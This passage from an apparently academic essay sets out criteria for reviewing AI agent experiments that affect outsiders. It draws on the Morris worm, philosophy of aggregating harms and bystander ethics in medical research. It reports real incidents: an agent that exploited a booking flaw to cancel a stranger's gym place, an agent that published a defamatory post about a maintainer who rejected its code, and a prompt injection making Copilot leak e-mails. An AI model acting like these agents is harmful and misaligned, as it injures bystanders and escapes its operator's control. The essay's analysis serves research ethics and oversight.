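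That is good evidence that a failure rate is a poor measure of damage, though the scenarios were simulated and the exact ratio depends on how the score weights its parts. The score is less useful for triggering a review because it merges severity, reach and reversibility into one number. A team whose agent scored badly could not tell whether to limit the agent's recipients, restrict its data or improve its backups.

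### Long runs

Running an agent for longer increases both its reach and the chance that something goes wrong. If each action has a probability *q* of a harmful error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per action, 200 actions give an 18% chance of at least one error, and 2,000 actions give about 86%. An agent that sends 30 messages an hour sends 2,000 in less than three days, and ten copies together send that many in under seven hours.

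Agents don't quite fit the formula's assumptions that every action carries the same risk and that errors are independent. Ten copies of the same model with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and an agent that fills in a template will repeat any error in it.

The next table keeps the average at 1 error per 1,000 actions and changes only how the errors cluster. In the middle row, the agent writes 100 templates and sends each to 20 people. Each template has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. In the last row, the only possible error is in the instructions, which affect all 2,000 messages.

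| How errors occur | Chance of at least one | Average number of errors, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 86% | 2.3 |
| In batches of 20 messages | 9.5% | 21 |
| In all 2,000 messages or none | 0.1% | 2,000 |

When errors cluster like this, a clean run is more likely, but a bad run is much worse. The 86% figure is therefore too high for an agent whose mistakes come mostly from shared causes. Such an agent isn't safer on average, though, and it needs a cap more than other agents do. The 86% figure still holds when one error causes others, as when an agent writes a wrong price into its notes and keeps quoting it. The first error is as likely as before, but more errors follow it.

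Few researchers have measured how agents' errors cluster. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) comes closest, by testing whether an agent that does damage on a task does so again when it repeats the task. It reports that no task leads to damage every time, and concludes that audits which run a task once cannot detect the problem. The task alone therefore doesn't determine the error, which rules out the most extreme clustering, but errors on the same task could still be strongly correlated.

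Short trials have a similar weakness even when errors are independent. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 error rate has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-action trial without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 actions with no harmful error. A trial that long is often bigger than the experiment itself, so most teams will have to rely on caps.

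Long runs also give the agent time to get into situations that nobody planned. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports on a two-week study, in a live laboratory, of agents that had e-mail, chat accounts, a command line and a memory that lasted between conversations. Twenty researchers used them, some trying to make them fail. The eleven case studies include agents that consumed resources without limit and unsafe behaviour that spread from one agent to another. The study looked for failures, so it can't show how common they are, but it shows that the number of misbehaving copies can grow during a run, which the simple model leaves out.

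### What the experiment leaves behind

Stopping the agent doesn't always stop its effects. Suppose the concert team switches its agent off after two weeks. Musicians keep writing to the account it opened on a listings site and waiting for replies. The agent has also set up a scheduled job, a program that runs automatically at fixed times, which e-mails every hall owner a reminder each Monday. And it has published a package, software for others to install, that reads hall calendars.

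The scheduled job is the simplest to deal with, if somebody knows it exists, and the package is harder. If 40 people a day install the package and the team takes it down after 90 days, it has reached 3,600 people since the experiment ended, which could easily be more than the agent reached while it was running. Taking it down does nothing for people who already have a copy. If the package has a fault, someone has to produce a corrected version and persuade them to install it.

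The hours in the model should run until the last account, job or package the agent left behind is gone, not just until the agent stops. A team can shorten that period by having the agent's environment record each of these items as the agent creates it, and by naming someone to remove them. Some review rules also set their own time limits. An item the team can't remove, such as a package that other people's software already depends on, has no end date, so its reach should count as the top level unless the team has a good reason to expect few users.

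### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. It was an early example of an experiment that went much further than its author intended. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the US Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed.

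Morris knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down, so the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. But other programmers could then protect their computers by making them falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He also expected copies to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, typically every week or two.

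Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a computer for an existing copy. If that happens seven times a week, a one-in-seven rule adds one copy a week, and the next shutdown removes it. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records over 225 infection attempts on one machine at the University of Chicago between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If all of them had got through, the same rule would have added about 32 copies in one night. Spafford says that one in seven copies never checked for others, and that this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. He also found that a copy due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while before it did, which added to the load.

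Morris soon noticed that the worm was spreading too fast, and a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with instructions for stopping it. According to Spafford, the worm was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. the previous day. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), which summarises the university's inquiry, puts the release shortly after 7:26 p.m. Either way, the warning went out within eleven hours, but overloaded machines and networks delayed it by well over 24 more. Some sites disconnected to protect themselves, which also kept them from receiving the repairs. The worm had blocked the channel people needed to stop it, so an operator should be able to stop an agent without relying on anything the agent can overload.

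Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report by the US government's audit office, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm infected 10% of MIT's machines, which somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Even after months of investigation, estimates of a famous incident's reach differed by a factor of six. A prediction can't be much more precise, which is another reason to grade reach in steps of ten.

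The harm at each site was mostly modest. The worm did not destroy files or reveal passwords, and its main cost was lost computing and staff time. The court put that cost at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation, while Hoy and colleagues report estimates of $72,500 and $100,000 from two government laboratories. Computer experts told them that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, which would have made the harm far more severe without changing the worm's reach.

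In the simple model, the number of copies is fixed, but each copy of Morris's worm could make more. If the number doubles every hour, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten hours, and a small error in the growth rate has a large effect on the total. An agent that can start copies of itself, or run self-copying code on outside machines, should therefore get the top level for reach unless something outside the agent limits the total. Morris had safeguards, but they depended on his estimate of how often copies would meet, and he had weakened one to make the worm harder to kill. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if his estimate was wrong by a factor of ten. Cornell's inquiry called the release a "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences.

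### Whether small harms add up

Counting people assumes that harm to more people is worse, other things being equal. Most people believe this, but some philosophers have denied it or accepted it only in some cases. Their disagreement affects how much the number of people should matter when the choice is between harm to many and a grave harm to one.

John Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) considers a choice between saving one stranger and saving five others. He argues that the larger number is no reason in itself to save the five, and suggests tossing a coin to give everyone the same chance. His main reason is that nobody experiences the total suffering. Fifty people's headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine, and Taurek sees no reason to give weight to the sum of their pains.

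Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that adding up pains doesn't mean turning them into one large pain. In his example, one person could sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, because they would involve more suffering. If fifty different people each have a headache that is about as bad, the total suffering is about the same. Taurek seems to accept such sums within a life and also compares the pains of different people, so it is hard to see why he finds a sum across lives unintelligible.

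This is a good answer to the claim that such sums make no sense. It leaves open whether such sums should decide what we do, and many people who accept Parfit's arithmetic would still spare one person agony before sparing any number of people a slight pain. Parfit suggests that they may be giving priority to whoever would be worst off, and tests this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness or any number of blind people from arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but if we save the one, he will be better off than the many, who will be both blind and arthritic. Anyone who would help the blind people here cannot believe that a greater harm to one person always outweighs smaller harms to many.

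T. M. Scanlon takes a position between the two in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks moral principles must be ones that no individual could reasonably reject, and that people can object only on their own behalf, so many people's minor complaints cannot be added together. In his example, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon says we should rescue him, however many viewers there are. But when the harms are comparable, as in a choice between saving one life and saving five, he thinks we should help the larger number, because otherwise the additional people would make no difference.

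Michael Otsuka disputes whether Scanlon can allow this without adding up claims. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) distinguishes the idea that five people's equal losses amount to a greater loss than one person's from the weaker idea that the additional people's losses should count for something, even if there is no greater loss. Counting heads requires only the weaker idea when the harms are equal, but something closer to the stronger one when a great many small harms compete with a grave one.

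Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two experiments. In the first, an agent could waste ten seconds for each of 21,600 people, or 60 hours in total. In the second, it could cost one person her job. If harms simply add up, the reviewer should weigh the 60 hours against the job, and should choose the first experiment if it affects enough people. Giving priority to the worst off would raise the number of people needed but wouldn't necessarily rule out that choice. On Scanlon's view, the reviewer should never choose the first experiment, however many people lose ten seconds, and headcount should matter only between harms of similar severity. On Taurek's view, headcount shouldn't matter even between similar harms.

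I think Scanlon's position is the best guide for a headcount criterion, mainly because the alternatives give awkward results in practice. Simply adding up harms would let a mass mailing rank above a serious risk to one person, and ignoring numbers would treat a scam that could ruin one person the same as one that could ruin a thousand. The weakness of Scanlon's position is that somebody has to decide which harms are similar, which is hard because harms range in small steps from ten lost seconds to a lost job.

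The number of people an agent reaches also matters to a reviewer who doesn't add up harms and cares only about the worst harm to any one person. Suppose that one recipient in 5,000 would be gravely harmed by an ordinary-looking message, such as somebody who will send their savings to anyone who asks. If the agent writes to 600 people, there is an 11% chance that at least one of them will be gravely harmed. If it writes to 21,600, the chance is about 99%. The reviewer therefore has a reason to prefer the smaller mailing, even though each recipient's own risk is 1 in 5,000 in both cases. The choice is between two set-ups, and under the larger one somebody will almost certainly suffer grave harm.

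## People who did not agree to the risk

The third criterion is whether the people an agent affects agreed to the risk. The concert agent might waste an hour each for ten volunteers and for ten hall owners who have never heard of the experiment. Reach and severity are the same for both groups, but only the volunteers knew about the risk and agreed to it.

### Six relations to an experiment

People can agree to a risk to different degrees, so a yes-or-no answer leaves out too much. The proposed scale below ranks people by whether they knew about the agent before it could affect them and whether they could refuse.

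| Level | Relation to the experiment | Knowledge and choice | In the concert example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator | Knows the plan and can stop the agent | The university team |
| 1 | Consenting participant | Hears about the risks first and can refuse or withdraw | A band that signs up to let the agent book it |
| 2 | User under terms of service | Accepted general terms beforehand and can stop using the service | A resident who looks for events through an app that the agent runs |
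| 3 | Counterparty, someone who chose to make a deal with the agent | Knows it is an agent and can walk away | A hall owner who negotiates with it |
| 4 | Stranger whom the agent contacts | Learns of the agent, if at all, when the message arrives | A hall owner opening the first e-mail |
| 5 | Bystander | Never learns of the agent and cannot refuse | A choir that loses its usual date because the agent booked the hall |

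The order is weakest between levels 2 and 3. Users agreed to terms of service in advance and have a company to complain to, but few people read those terms. A hall owner who answers an e-mail signed by an AI agent may well understand her position better than users understand theirs. A user should therefore count as level 2 only if the terms mention this kind of experiment, and otherwise as level 4.

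Level 3 also requires that the other side know it is dealing with an agent. Some people on r/ChangeMyView answered the AI accounts willingly, but they didn't know they were talking to AI, so they belong at level 4.

A person's level can change during an experiment. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, a reporter describes receiving a publicity e-mail from an account that identified itself as an AI agent. The reporter was at level 4 when the e-mail arrived and moved to level 3 by writing back to test the agent, first asking it for a hundred digits of pi.

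An experiment's grade should be the highest level that applies to anyone its set-up can affect. An average would hide one bystander's high level among the low levels of forty volunteers.

The scale ranks bystanders above strangers because bystanders can do less to protect themselves. The hall owner can delete the e-mail, but the choir can do nothing. Somebody might object that strangers should rank higher, because the team uses the hall owner to get data and harms the choir only as a side effect. Many philosophers think using someone is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. The scale doesn't measure whether an experiment uses people, so a reviewer should still ask about that, even when the level is low.

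### Public addresses and open repositories

Most of the strangers an agent writes to have published an address, but this seems to permit only messages that fit the address's purpose. A hall that lists a bookings address on its website wants enquiries, so an agent can reasonably ask the price of a Saturday in June for a concert its team really plans to hold. The hall has not invited researchers to test whether its staff will reveal other customers' bookings.

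An open repository, a public store of a program's source code, is a similar case. Its licence usually lets anyone copy and change the code, so an agent that works on a private copy affects nobody. If the agent sends its changes back to the project, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to read them, and the licence doesn't cover the maintainer's time. Some projects publish rules for contributors. Maintainers whose rules welcome automated changes have come close to consenting. If the rules forbid such changes, a team that lets its agent submit them anyway is overriding a refusal, which is worse than not asking.

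Publishing an address or repository is consent to a certain kind of contact, but not to an experiment. A team could reasonably move the recipient from level 4 to level 3 if the message is of the kind invited, the agent identifies itself as an AI, and the team wants what the agent is requesting. The last condition matters because a hall owner could otherwise waste half an hour pricing a concert that nobody plans to hold.

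### The argument from non-consent

The reason to care about these levels when deciding on review can be set out as an argument:

1. Imposing a risk on people without their consent needs a justification.
2. An agent that acts outside the laboratory imposes such risks.
3. The people at risk often cannot give their consent individually.
4. Therefore an independent review should stand in for their consent.

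The conclusion doesn't follow from these three premises alone. They show that somebody has to judge whether the justification is good enough, but that could be the research team. The argument also needs the premise that the team shouldn't be the judge, because it gets the results while others bear the risk. Few people would dispute this premise, so the disagreement is mostly about the other three premises.

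### The paralysis objection

If imposing a risk always required consent, people could do very little. Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) that almost any clinical trial affects outsiders, even if only by adding traffic around the clinic. If the neighbours had the same rights as participants, any of them could stop the trial by refusing, and any of them could change their mind later.

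Ordinary life has the same problem. Steel imagines that driving somewhere slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, while staying at home slightly raises the risk that his floor will collapse on the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour cannot both have a veto.

This is a decisive objection to the view that risks always need consent. But the first premise is only that they need a justification, which could be something other than consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a claim not to be put at risk by others, but that a fair exchange of risks can override it. Pedestrians, for example, accept a small risk from drivers because they too drive, or use things that arrive by road, and they are better off with the whole arrangement than without it.

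An ordinary enquiry fits this account well, because hall owners put up with e-mails from strangers and get bookings in return. An experiment fits it less well, because the hall owners bear the risk while the team gets a paper, and the hall owners don't run experiments on the university in return. The team could reply that everyone gains from knowing more about agents, but such a general benefit could excuse almost any study. To apply Hansson's test, somebody also has to decide whether the exchange is fair, and a research team has an obvious reason to decide that it is.

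Steel instead thinks that communities do have a right to decide what risks people may take within them, and that in a democracy they exercise this right through their laws. On his view, researchers who obey the law already have the community's permission. If that were enough, a lawful experiment would need no further review to protect third parties.

However, the law may not have considered the risk. Steel himself notes that US research rules set no specific limit on the risks to people outside a study. That gap is hard to treat as a decision to allow something, especially with agents, which are much newer than the rules. He also accepts that consulting a community can improve the quality of its permission where its institutions work badly. He asks whether researchers need the community's permission, but a university can have good reasons to review experiments that the law permits.

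### Businesses do the same every day

Companies send unrequested e-mails, post advertisements and phone strangers without asking an ethics committee. If the concert agent sends the same enquiry that a human organiser would, it is unclear what risk the experiment adds.

SACHRP, a US government advisory committee on research ethics, takes a similar position in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It recommends that review boards consider harm to people outside a study when the risk is more than minimal, but not routinely when it is no more likely or serious than the risks of daily life. The committee calls these people "non-subjects". It avoids "bystander" because the word suggests that they are physically present, and "third party" because it may suggest that they matter less.

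The objection works for the individual e-mail, but an agent that can send an ordinary enquiry can usually send other things too. The pitch in Semafor was like those reporters get all the time, except that the agent had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters, which would get a human publicist into trouble. Common practice is also a weak defence when people dislike the practice, as with the spam that most people get daily.

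As with reversibility, the grade has to exempt trivial effects, or every agent on the live web would be at level 5. To keep teams from judging their own risks, the institution could publish a list of effects that don't count, such as viewing public pages at a human pace or sending a single genuine enquiry to a business's published address. A team could then claim the exemption only if its set-up limits the agent to things on the list. (This is a proposal, and nobody has tested such a list.)

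### Notice and opting out

The third premise is that it is often impossible to get individual consent. A team might answer that it doesn't need such consent. The agent could begin each message by explaining that it is an AI taking part in a university study, and promise not to write again to anyone who objects. This takes almost no effort and gives strangers some of what consent would give them.

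However, the notice arrives with the message, so it can't prevent the first interruption. It also doesn't help the choir, which never gets a message. In some studies the notice would change the result, as it probably would have on r/ChangeMyView. SACHRP leaves the decision to review boards, which may look for ways to inform people, or may decide against it because the risk is low or because telling them would be impracticable or harmful.

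Sometimes a team can ask third parties whether they accept a risk. In some studies of HIV treatment, participants stop taking their medicine for a while, which may expose their sexual partners to infection. Ethicists haven't agreed on what researchers owe those partners. In *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, Eyal (2019) proposes that a protective measure should be mandatory for now if it protects people substantially, takes little time, effort or money, and wrongs nobody else. Under this rule, he would let known, steady partners refuse the risk on their own behalf, at least in small early trials. He thinks contacting casual partners individually is usually impracticable.

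The same distinction applies to agents. If the concert team has a list of twelve halls, it can call each one and ask, and those that agree become consenting participants at level 1, but it can't do this with five thousand. So the third premise is true of only some experiments, most often those with a long reach. A team that can ask everyone and chooses not to should have to explain why. Sometimes it will have a good reason, for example that hall owners who expect an AI agent will treat it differently.

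Another option is to avoid exposing outsiders to the risk. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of research that deliberately infects volunteers, describes isolating the volunteers while they are contagious. This brings the risk to others close to zero, so researchers don't need outsiders' consent, but it is a considerable burden on the volunteers. An agent could similarly be tested with mailboxes in which volunteers play the hall owners. The main drawback is that volunteers may not behave as real hall owners would.

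When none of this is possible, a review has to substitute for consent. Consent filters out risks that are too high and leaves the decision with the person who bears them. A reviewer can do only the first. A hall owner who learns that a committee approved the experiment can still rightly say that nobody asked her. Reviewers therefore have reason to be stricter on behalf of strangers than on behalf of volunteers.

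### Whether review boards should weigh the risk

Medical ethicists have argued for two decades about a closely related question: how to treat the risks that research poses to people who are not its subjects. In the United States, institutional review boards approve research on human subjects under federal rules that deal almost entirely with protecting those subjects. But studies can harm other people too. A volunteer given a live vaccine can pass it on to a relative. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left men's syphilis untreated, which put their sexual partners at risk.

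David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that the general duty to avoid harm requires review boards to consider such people, at least when the research affects them directly. Jonathan Kimmelman, who had documented the problem the year before, argues in *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* (2020) that boards are best placed to signal to researchers and sponsors that bystanders deserve protection. Sometimes, he says, a board need only certify that another body, such as a drug regulator, has dealt with the risk. SACHRP took the same position in 2022, arguing in part that the US government's reparations to the infected partners and children of the Tuskegee subjects imply that researchers' responsibilities extend beyond the people they study.

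In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to decide whether surgeons could give a dying man a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease to humans. The board limited itself to the patient's interests only after somebody assured it that others knew about the wider risk.

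Hausman accepts that somebody has to consider such risks, and gives four reasons why it should not be a review board:

- Protecting outsiders requires general policy, and boards have no way to make policy or to coordinate their decisions.
- Research without human subjects, on plants or nanotechnology for example, can put outsiders at risk in the same way. Boards would be swamped if they reviewed it all, and if they didn't, two systems would be doing the same job.
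- Protecting outsiders can conflict with protecting subjects, so boards might do their existing job less well.
- Subjects consent and outsiders usually don't, so outsiders need stricter protection. A board that handled both would probably apply the same standard to both.

The second reason matters most for agents. Most agent experiments have no human subjects in the usual sense, so a review board would never see them. SREGym, for example, answers "not applicable" to the ethics question. The lack of human subjects also means the third reason hardly applies. The first reason supports a published trigger for review, because a general rule about which experiments need review is the kind of policy that Hausman says a board can't make for itself.

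He also distinguishes between harm caused by doing the research and harm caused by its findings, and thinks boards are even less suited to judging the second. Under US rules, boards are already supposed to leave out the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, as PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* explains. The scale above covers only the first kind of harm. If spammers later copy a method the concert team publishes, that may be a good reason to worry about the study, but it is unrelated to the access the agent had.

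Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, come closest to proposing a review trigger. They had served on an expert panel on whether researchers could ethically infect volunteers in a trial with the Zika virus, which can spread through sex, pregnancy and mosquitoes. According to Steel, the report on that trial held that risks to people who can't know about them, avoid them or consent to them are reasonable only if they are near zero. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Seema Shah complains that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. The 2018 paper recommends that funding agencies watch for substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and for contentious risk in research whose social value is highly uncertain. A small group from a national pool of reviewers would then assess the study and publish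 its opinion.

A team can usually establish beforehand whether bystanders can protect themselves, and this roughly separates level 5 from level 4. Deciding whether the risk is "substantial" takes judgement, so it is better left to the reviewer than made part of the trigger. A near-zero standard would be excessive for agents in general. It makes sense for a virus that can harm an unborn child, but a misdirected e-mail that wastes ten seconds doesn't need the same precautions.

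Hausman is not alone in opposing a wider scope for the boards. *Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020), published in the same journal issue as Kimmelman's paper, also makes a case against it. *Looking Beyond the IRB*, a reply to a proposal that boards should consider harm to groups, shares the worry about harm but describes the boards as overburdened and short of resources, and looks for other mechanisms. These objections to giving review boards the work don't show that nobody should do it, and an institution could have a different committee review agent experiments.

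### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man, Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. It found a way around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it could move him up. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the reservation of the first person on the list, which worked and moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, the system returned an error.

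The evidence is mostly Andrew's own account. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that he works for a company that sells AI products, and that many readers doubted the story for that reason. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 30 April and names the model as Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the exact model wasn't specified. The case is still useful if some of the details are wrong, because an incident like this requires only a capable agent and a missing check.

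The removal looks minor in reach and severity, since it affected one person, who lost a chance at an exercise class. Its reversibility is less clear. The agent couldn't restore the person's place, but the gym's staff presumably could have until the class was held, so the removal fits the category Waghmare and Sufi call hard to recover (R3). It is at level 5 on the consent scale, because the person in first place had no dealings with Andrew or his agent and no way to object. A rule based only on reach and severity would have allowed it.

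The missing check was a fault in the gym's software that Andrew could not have been expected to know about. An agent that can do more than its user intended is also a problem in itself. But the request alone should have shown that somebody else was involved, because someone who is fourth on a waiting list can move up to third only if a person ahead leaves or loses their place. In auctions, job applications and hospital appointments, too, one person's success often comes at another's expense. Teams should therefore ask who loses if the agent succeeds, as well as what its tools can do.

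Some losses to third parties should not raise the grade. If the concert agent books the last free Saturday in the normal way, another band misses out, but halls have always worked like that, and the other band could have booked first. This is a fair exchange of risks in Hansson's sense. Removing someone from a waiting list is different, because nobody joins one on the understanding that other people's software may remove them.

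ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, says the user had not explicitly approved the removal. It recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users. An approval prompt would have helped only if it had shown Andrew that the "test" would cancel a real person's place. The agent said afterwards that it should have used a dry run.

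The case also weakens Steel's argument that obeying the law is permission enough. A technology lawyer told ABC News that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The Next Web lists Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the gym as possibly to blame, with little settled law to decide between them. A community that hasn't decided who is responsible for a harm can hardly have agreed to the risk of it.

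### Harm to the operator

Agents can also harm the people who run them. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, define an agent's owner as whoever deploys it, gives it access to resources and is accountable for what it does, which is close to "operator" as used here. An agent causes owner-harm if the owner is worse off after it acts than before, and at least one of its actions helped to cause the change. They list eight kinds, including leaked passwords, destroyed files and decisions that nobody authorised. In one of their examples, Air Canada's chatbot committed the airline to refund terms it had not approved.

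Harm of this kind belongs at level 0. The operator chose the tools, can remove them, and benefits if the experiment works. An institution may want to review such experiments to protect its own money and data, but the argument from non-consent is not a reason to do so. Level 0 applies only when the operator is risking its own property. If the concert team's agent can spend the university's money, the university has to have agreed, and a department that did not know of the risk is a third party if the agent drains its budget.

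Harm to an agent's deployer often spreads to other people. Zhang and Jiang give three main incidents in which, they write, the deployer and not a third party bore the harm. In one, researchers showed that a malicious calendar invitation could make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive e-mails to outsiders. But if those e-mails include confidential messages from a supplier, the supplier's secrets leak too. A team that connects an agent to a working mailbox should therefore count everyone who has written to it among the people at risk.

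The gym case shows how different the two kinds of harm are. Andrew moved up a place, so by the definition he suffered no owner-harm, unless his alarm at what the agent did mattered more to him than the place. A less scrupulous user would have benefited. The person who was first on the list lost their place either way, and the owner's *U* doesn't include that loss.

Safety tests can be equally narrow. Zhang and Jiang ran one defence system on two existing benchmarks. On AgentHarm, a set of requests for help with crimes against others, it caught all 176 harmful scenarios. On AgentDojo, where hidden instructions turn an agent against its own user, it stopped 4 of 27 attacks. A general-purpose language model did about equally well on both (62.7% and 59.3%). Zhang and Jiang therefore blame the defence's rules, which were tied to particular tools, and don't conclude that harm to an agent's owner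 is harder to detect. Both benchmarks involve somebody with bad intentions, and Andrew had none, so a good score on either would be poor evidence that an agent will leave other people's bookings alone.

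## Browsing, posting, messaging, spending and running code, graded one by one

Two agents with the same kind of access can deserve very different grades. One agent with a mailbox might write only to ten colleagues who have agreed to test it, while another might write to any address it can find. So each of the five kinds of access below has a low case and a high case. The sixth kind, acting over long periods, has no cases of its own because it mainly raises the reach of the other five.

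An experiment's *profile* is its set of grades, one for each criterion. Reversibility runs from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), reach from up to 10 people to more than 10,000, and consent from level 0 (the operator) to level 5 (bystanders). Severity has three levels, which seem enough for a first attempt. A slight harm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time or irritates them. In a serious harm, the person loses money, work or reputation that they can probably recover. A grave harm threatens something they may never get back, such as their safety, livelihood or savings.

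### Browsing

An agent that opens a few dozen public pages at a human reader's speed leaves only entries in the websites' logs. Nothing needs undoing, and viewing pages at that pace is on the proposed list of effects that don't count towards the consent grade. Browsing like this gets a low grade only if the agent has no private data that a visit could leak.

In the high case, the harm comes from the number of requests. A thousand extra requests won't noticeably affect a national newspaper's website, but they may take down a village theatre's site on the morning its tickets go on sale.

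Website owners have long had two ways to ask automated visitors to limit their activity, both of which rely on the visitors' cooperation. A robots.txt file lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may read. A busy server can also add a Retry-After line to an error message to specify how long a visitor should wait before trying again.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI search agents cooperate. They built two websites and asked the agents questions that only somebody who had read a particular page could answer. Each page contained a unique code, so the researchers could match every answer to the requests in their server logs.

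Only Anthropic's agent requested robots.txt, and it had done so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues saw no such request from OpenAI's agent, and none that they could trace to xAI's. They conclude that neither of these two agents honours the file. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because both test sites allowed every crawler, so no agent broke a ban. Still, an agent that never reads the file could obey a ban only by chance.

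The Retry-After test returned errors with an instruction to wait ten seconds. None of the three agents waited and then tried again, but the effects on the site differed. Anthropic's agent gave up after one request, which placed no further burden on the site's owner. OpenAI's retried one of the two errors before the ten seconds had passed, and xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. The next table shows how many requests a single question produced in other conditions.

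| What the test site did | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked normally (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Returned a temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Returned "forbidden" or "not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Redirected the agent in an endless loop (redirects followed) | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

If a team asks a thousand questions in an hour, each about a different page of one small site, Anthropic's agent would send about 1,000 requests and xAI's about 6,000. If the pages are 2 MB each, xAI's agent would download about 12 GB, although Chen and colleagues found that it reads only the first half megabyte of a page. In some studies, caching reduces the load because all three companies reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer other customers' questions.

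A website owner who objects to xAI's agent can't easily block it, because its requests look like those of an ordinary browser and come from more than a thousand networks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, by contrast, identify themselves. An agent that ignores a published ban or hides from the owner belongs at level 5, because it leaves the owner no better off than someone who couldn't refuse.

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its agent because a person starts each visit. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers and doesn't mention visits that a user requests. OpenAI's argument is reasonable when one person wants to know what one page says, since the agent's visit replaces theirs. It is much weaker when a research team's script sends the agent a thousand questions and nobody wants to read the pages.

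A team that buys a search service doesn't control how many requests the service sends, and the service's behaviour can change without notice. During the study, Anthropic's agent began fetching fresh copies of pages marked "do not store" instead of reusing earlier ones. The test sites were new, and the companies may treat established sites differently. A team that wants a low grade should therefore cap questions per site, or use its own browsing tool that reads robots.txt and limits its request rate.

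Overloading a site is graded R3 (hard to recover) because it affects availability. An overload could turn away hundreds of visitors, and the owner may lose a morning's ticket sales.

### Posting

The low case is a post, labelled as AI-written, in a closed forum that the team runs for a few dozen volunteers. Even this post is R4, because the volunteers can't unread it. Its other grades are at or near the bottom of their scales.

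The high case happened in February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the change was a minor performance improvement made in response to a request labelled as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved.

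The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his past contributions and looked online for his personal information. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator's account, which Shambaugh published, describes very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not ask for the attack or read it beforehand, and left the agent running for six days afterwards.

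It's not certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it did, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. If a human wrote it, the case isn't evidence about agents. Whether the operator was involved matters a great deal for blame but doesn't change the grade, because either way the set-up let an agent publish anything about anybody.

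The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and had already spread. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story but had to retract its article because the reporter had used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh never said. A correction to the original post would not have reached every reader promptly either. When Chen and colleagues changed a page on their test sites, OpenAI's agent kept giving the old version for about half an hour, and Anthropic's and xAI's did so for a day or more. These were ordinary updates, but a corrected accusation would presumably be just as slow to reach people who ask a chatbot about the person accused.

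The readers were either strangers (level 4) or bystanders (level 5). Shambaugh found out about the post because the agent linked to it where it had proposed the change, but an agent that can write about anyone can also write about people who never see the post. The set-up should therefore be graded level 5.

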